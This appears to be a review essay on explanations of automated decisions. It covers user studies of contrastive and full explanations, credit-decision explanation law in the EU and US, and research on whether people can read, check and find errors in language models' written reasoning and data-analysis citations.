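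In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes, and does not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it does not have a mixer.

After the three scenarios for each system, participants answered questions about their trust in it. The table gives each group's median on a scale from 1 to 5.

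| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The paper reports the median trust scores for full explanations inconsistently. Where Winikoff compares full explanations with contrastive ones, the medians are 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, but in the comparison with no explanation they are reversed. One passage must have swapped them, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which. Either way, trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). The study therefore gives some evidence that a short explanation is better for trust than a long one, but not that it is better than no explanation, since neither kind differed significantly from none.

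After each scenario, participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less sure of this than people given none. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, the drone flies to a charging station.

The full explanations in these two scenarios may have reduced trust because they sounded odd. A robot that flips a pancake and then says it wants to make pancakes is telling people something they already knew, which might make them wonder whether it is working properly. Winikoff mentions an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and its researchers also suspected that telling people what they already knew was the cause. Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust if they are too long or complex,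 but information overload seems unlikely here because each full explanation had only four short parts.

The lower trust in the drone has another possible cause. In two of the drone's three scenarios, participants read that it had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation described its task as guiding the first responder. The contrastive explanations left the task out. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had a good reason, unrelated to the explanation's length, to trust the drone less. The mismatch can't explain the result with the robot.

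### When the foil is wrong

At the end of the survey, all participants saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

People wanted the full explanation in the same two scenarios where it had lowered confidence. In the pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Most people wouldn't expect a robot to throw a pancake, and were more likely to wonder why it flipped the pancake at that moment. It did so because the first side was ready, but the contrastive explanation had left out that reason.

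The drone's explanation has the same problem. Its battery is low, so it flies to a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. This is true but leaves out the low battery, which is probably the only thing most people wanted to know. Winikoff recommends making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having users state it themselves.

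All the actions in the survey were appropriate, so Winikoff could count higher trust as an improvement. The survey doesn't show what would happen if the drone flew to the wrong place. A short, confident reason might also make people trust that mistake more, which would be overreliance. The survey also asked people to rate their own understanding rather than testing it, and the contrastive group's rating was significantly higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). If the six tests were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about a quarter of the time.

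An earlier study of self-driving cars, which Winikoff cites, compared contrastive explanations with ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they made people significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### Why the two experiments need not conflict

Kulesza and colleagues found that people who saw fuller explanations understood more. Winikoff found greater trust among people who saw less. These results are compatible because the experiments added different things to the explanation.

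In the music study, more completeness meant a broader description of the system, such as the flowchart of how it chose artists and songs. In the robot study, a full explanation covered more of the factors behind one action but contained no overview of how the robot made decisions. The music study's explanations that most resembled Winikoff's full ones were those with high soundness and low completeness. People who received them got a lot of detail about each song and little about the system, and their understanding was among the worst. Both studies suggest that extra detail about a single decision isn't much help without an overview.

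The trust questions differed too. In the music study, the questions were about whether the explanations were accurate and complete, and the fullest explanations got the highest ratings. Winikoff asked about trust in the robot or drone. A person who believes an explanation can trust the robot less because of it.

People may also need different explanations for different tasks. To correct a recommender, a user needs a fairly general picture of how it would react to many possible changes, and the participants in the music study had up to two hours to build one. Someone puzzled by a single robot action mostly needs to know why the robot didn't do what they expected. Miller's account fits this second need better than the first. A direct test would give complete and partial explanations to users of the same system, then measure what they learned and whether they trusted it.

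### The phone contract in Vienna

A person who wants to contest a credit refusal is also asking about one decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by automated means alone. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what that information must include.

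A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It argued that it did not have to disclose more because its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, and another court in Vienna then had to decide what information the agency had to give CK.

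The Vienna court appointed an expert, whose list came close to a full decision trace:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the agency had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the other information was accurate.

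The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as the standard. It held that a company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form that the person can easily understand. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making" is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty.

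Under the ruling, a company can still hand over a trace, but the trace alone isn't enough if an ordinary person can't follow it. The Court objected to formulas and lists of steps because they are hard to understand, so the three-step trace of the email tree may well be concise and intelligible enough to pass, though the Court did not consider a model that small.

"Actually applied" implies that the explanation must be faithful. A company can leave out most of the calculation, but it can't describe a simpler method that it didn't use. Kulesza and colleagues' fallback advice was the opposite, to give up soundness before completeness. The Court's priorities seem better for CK, because she can't effectively challenge a decision if the reasons she receives aren't the real ones.

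The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, and it serves much the same purpose as a contrastive explanation whose foil is approval. It is short and useful to someone who wants to know what counted against them, but Xuan and colleagues found that people often misread counterfactuals.

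The ruling leaves some doubt about how much detail a company must give. In the English text of the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The press release, the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the system used that data. The press release isn't binding, but its version fits better with the duty to explain the procedure.

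If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Someone with more expertise than CK might therefore examine the formula even if she never does. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert it to the ruling.

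### Principal reasons in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender must give the "principal reasons" but doesn't have to list every factor that lowered the score.

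The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender really considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it seems strange. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

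The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. Most people could guess that, but an applicant given "number of loans" as a reason wouldn't know whether they had too few or too many.

With a scoring formula, the lender also needs a way to pick the principal reasons. The CFPB accepts several. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. These can lead to different answers, as in this invented example:

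| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 25 | 28 |
| Payment history | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 80 | 108 |

The applicant's largest gap is 20 points on payment history when compared with people who just passed, but 30 points on income when compared with all applicants. A lender could truthfully give either as the first reason. The choice of comparison matters here for the same reason that the choice of baseline matters in SHAP. The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time, because they only need to reach the pass mark.

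For a time, the CFPB also had guidance on complex models. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. Rudin objects to such explanations on similar grounds, but the CFPB didn't rule them out.

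The CFPB withdrew this document on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Another circular, on how lenders should use the sample forms for giving reasons, appears in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. Lenders must still give accurate principal reasons, because the law and the regulation require it. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The official interpretation still contains the advice about four reasons.

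### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

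Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. For a fully automated refusal like CK's, the right to an explanation therefore comes mainly from the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a score. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it isn't obvious how far the delay affects it.

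Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan mainly because they moved house six months ago. In the US, the bank's notice could give only "length of residence" as the reason. Under the GDPR, the bank might tell the applicant that two years at the same address would have been enough. Under Article 86, if a loan officer had relied on a score, the bank would have to explain what part the score played and state that length of residence was one of the main elements of the decision. Any of these answers would be much shorter than the decision trace and more useful to most applicants, but none necessarily includes the moving date the bank has on file. If that date is wrong, an applicant in the EU can find out by using a separate GDPR right to see the data itself.

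## The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now generate step-by-step text before they answer. A model asked about the short follow-up from a known author might write that the email is short, it is a follow-up, and the user knows the author, so the user will read it. The decision tree's trace has the same content, and anyone who can read can follow it.

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a language model's written reasoning comes before the answer and can change it. The reasoning becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next token. Developers train models to write out their reasoning because it makes their answers more accurate.

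But the text is an input to the model's computation, not a record of it. The tree's trace includes "Author is known" because the tree ran that test. When a language model writes the same sentence, the text doesn't show the arithmetic that produced it (attribution graphs are one attempt to show it). Written reasoning can therefore omit something that drove the answer, or include steps that had no effect on it.

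Suppose the person asking about the email adds, "I'm fairly sure he reads these." The model might answer "reads" because of that remark but write only about length, thread and author. Each sentence would be true and the conclusion would follow. To find out whether the remark mattered, someone would have to ask again without it and compare the answers.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites work from 2023 which found that a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect the factors that determine its prediction. Developers now generally describe this reasoning as useful for spotting some problems, but not as a complete or reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

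### Which sentences made a difference

A program can find the redundant tests in a decision trace by dropping them one at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed sentences from written reasoning in a similar way:

1. Pick one sentence of the reasoning as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep the rest.
3. Have the model generate the target sentence again, with randomness switched off.
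4. If the new sentence has a different meaning, the deleted one influenced the target.

They did this with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school maths problems. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to each make 50 choices, picking the influential sentence from four candidates. Participants even saw what the target would have changed to. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

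In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to something else. A different sentence before the target looks like the obvious choice because it repeats the problem's details, including the 60 metres.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. The length of the sprint is in the original problem too, so the model could find it there after the researchers deleted the repetition. When information appears in two places, deleting either one may not change what the model writes, even if the model needs the information. The method also tests effects on the next sentence, not on the answer.

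This is good evidence that readers can't tell which sentences steer the text, but it doesn't measure how often the text omits the real cause of an answer. Readers of a decision trace may not spot redundant tests either, but they can work them out from the tree, while readers of a language model's text have nothing comparable to use.

### Ratings of four kinds of reasoning

Raw reasoning is also hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared it with three alternatives. They showed 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, five questions about a person's life with the answers and reasoning. The four kinds were:

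- Raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1.
- Summaries of that reasoning by another language model, in under 100 words.
- Explanations that the other model wrote after the fact.
- Correct reasoning generated by an ordinary algorithm, which picked out the relevant facts.

Participants rated the text from 1 to 5. The last column shows how mentally demanding they found the task, where lower is better.

| Kind of text | Understood the reasoning | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
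|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 reasoning | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| After-the-fact explanations | 4.27 | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Algorithm's correct reasoning | 4.56 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of 125 whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably averages.)

Raw reasoning did significantly worse than the algorithm's on every measure. In the workload results, the gap in mental demand between raw reasoning and summaries is almost two points, but the paper reports it as not significant, which is surprising for groups of this size.

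Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small language models on each kind of text and tested them on new questions. For three of the four, raw R1 reasoning, which people found hardest to follow, led to the most accurate answers. The algorithm's reasoning, which people found easiest to follow, was among the worst for training, along with deliberately incorrect reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text to improve models and produce explanations for people separately.

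A separate explanation would probably be more readable, but it is post-hoc, so readers would need other evidence that it is faithful. The participants' ratings can't provide that evidence. They gave the algorithm's text 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, although the algorithm had simply looked up the relevant facts. They also rated "faithfulness", but the study defined this as reasoning that had no major gaps and matched the facts in the question.

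The study didn't test comprehension. Someone who rated a summary 5 for understanding may have understood it, or may just have found it short and pleasant to read.

### What readers learned from ReTrace

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, tested comprehension. Their system, ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide R1's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. It then summarises each phase. Readers see the summaries either as blocks that fill the screen or along a timeline, and can click through to the original sentences.

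The 18 participants each worked through three problems, one with raw text and one with each of the two displays. They answered questions about the reasoning and then rated the experience. The table gives either the median or the number of participants who answered correctly.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | | | |
| Summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
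| Error in estimating how much of the text was checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found the step where the reasoning became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| **Rated** | | | |
| Ease (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Logical soundness of the reasoning (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

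Felder and colleagues conclude that both displays improved comprehension, but the evidence is weak. The only test result they report as significant is that participants estimated how much of the text was checking more accurately with the blocks than with the raw text. The displays showed that percentage directly, so participants only had to read it off. Participants' better strategy summaries are more encouraging, though the summaries on screen may have helped them write these. Participants were worst at finding the confident step when they used the timeline.

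The evidence on effort is better. People rated the blocks as significantly less work than raw text and the timeline as significantly easier. All but one person preferred one of the displays.

The study measured trust by whether people could judge the answer correctly, how confident they were in that judgment, and how sound they found the reasoning. The displays made no clear difference to any of these. Almost everyone judged the answers correctly even with raw text, which Felder and colleagues attribute to easy questions. The displays might help with harder questions, but we can't tell from this study.

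The displays did help some participants notice how repetitive the reasoning was. Checking made up 65% of the steps for a simple maths problem and 88% for a question about dates in a historical passage. One participant noted that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. Written reasoning can contain many more steps than are needed to explain the answer, as can a path through a decision tree.

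### How many planted errors readers find

People who read a model's reasoning often want to know whether it contains a mistake. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they sometimes or often review model reasoning. Researchers measure how well people find mistakes by planting errors in the reasoning and counting how many readers notice them.

Lim and colleagues gave 50 participants, recruited in university classes, short solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. The table leaves out the sixth format, a direct answer.

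| Format | Planted errors located | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Preferred overall by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Several attempts, showing one with the majority answer | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

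Plain steps did best on both tests, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. In the closing survey, the series of smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, but it also led to the most false alarms.

These percentages are based on few judgments. Each participant judged each format once in this task, so 7.7% is probably two false alarms out of 26 and 20.8% is probably five out of 24. The formats also didn't cover quite the same problems. For questions about facts in long passages, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problems and template formats. The ranking could easily change in a larger study.

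Participants in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' study found more errors with interactive layouts than with ordinary text. The layouts kept the same solution and made it easier to inspect, for example by giving each number its own colour. Lim and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but their formats changed the solution itself, and a plan or template gives the reader more to check. Adding structure probably helps when it makes the steps easier to check, but not when it only adds steps.

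Both studies probably overestimate how many errors people would find in everyday use. The solutions were only a few steps long, while Felder and colleagues cite a reasoning model that averages more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions. Participants also knew that they were looking for errors. Nine out of ten of the solutions that Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues prepared contained an error.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used a harder subject, where readers can't simply redo the calculation. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

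| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People missed most of the omissions, perhaps because readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text but have to think of a missing step themselves. Some may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Omissions were the most common problem when Park and colleagues examined explanations that six models had written, with no errors planted in them.

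People who missed an error in the reasoning trusted the model about as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already distrusted the model may have looked harder for errors.

Confident wording also seemed to make people less critical. They reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases like "without doubt", compared with 47.0% for neutral wording. But these figures appear to include reasoning that had no errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

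Language models can help find omissions, but they also raise many false alarms. When Park and colleagues asked a model specifically to look for missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

A careful reader could find the planted omissions because they left gaps in the argument. If a model answered "reads" because of the remark in the question but didn't mention the remark, its argument about length, thread and author would have no such gap. Even a reader who caught every planted error in these experiments could not find that omission by reading the reasoning.

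### Code and citations for claims about data

When a chatbot analyses a data file, it can provide a more reliable record than its written reasoning, because it usually runs a program to get the numbers. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that saves each operation and its result. Their example is a claim that 31.3% of an online shop's South African mobile visitors abandoned their carts. Pointing at the number opens a citation with these steps:

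1. Keep only visits from mobile devices.
2. Keep only visits from South Africa.
3. Count how many visitors added something to the cart (67.3%) and how many reached the checkout (36%).
4. Subtract, which gives 31.3%.

This is close to a decision trace for the number. The reader can see what the percentage refers to, but not why the language model reported this number or whether the steps were the right ones for the user's question.

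Law and colleagues tested citations in two experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten claims on a scale from −3 to +3. The claims came with citations, with the program code and its output, or with nothing. All ten claims were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Average rating | Nothing | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
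| First experiment: own understanding of the system's steps | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| Second experiment: own understanding of the system's steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| Second experiment: accuracy of correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment: accuracy of wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

In the first experiment, people with citations said they understood the system's steps significantly better than people with code did, but in the second there was no significant difference. Law and colleagues suggest that the errors confused some people with citations, who could follow the steps but couldn't see why the system had got things wrong.

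Neither experiment tested whether people understood the steps. The ratings are a poor substitute, because even people who saw no steps rated their understanding of the steps at about 1, well above the midpoint of the scale.

Judging by their ratings of wrong claims, people seemed much better at detecting errors with citations than with code. But the citations marked every wrong claim and the conflicting result in red, while people with code had to find the errors themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people pay attention to a red warning, but it isn't a fair test of whether citations are better than code for detecting errors.

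The results for code show more about whether seeing the computation helps. Without any warnings, people who saw the code rated wrong claims 2.4 points lower than correct ones, while people who saw nothing rated the wrong claims slightly higher. Some errors were easy to spot by checking the output, such as a claim of "over 2,000 times" when the program had calculated 1,844. In others, the program had left out a step, so that a claim about people aged 45 to 70 rested on data for all ages. Park and colleagues' results suggest that readers would miss more errors of the second kind, but Law and colleagues give only the average for all four wrong claims.
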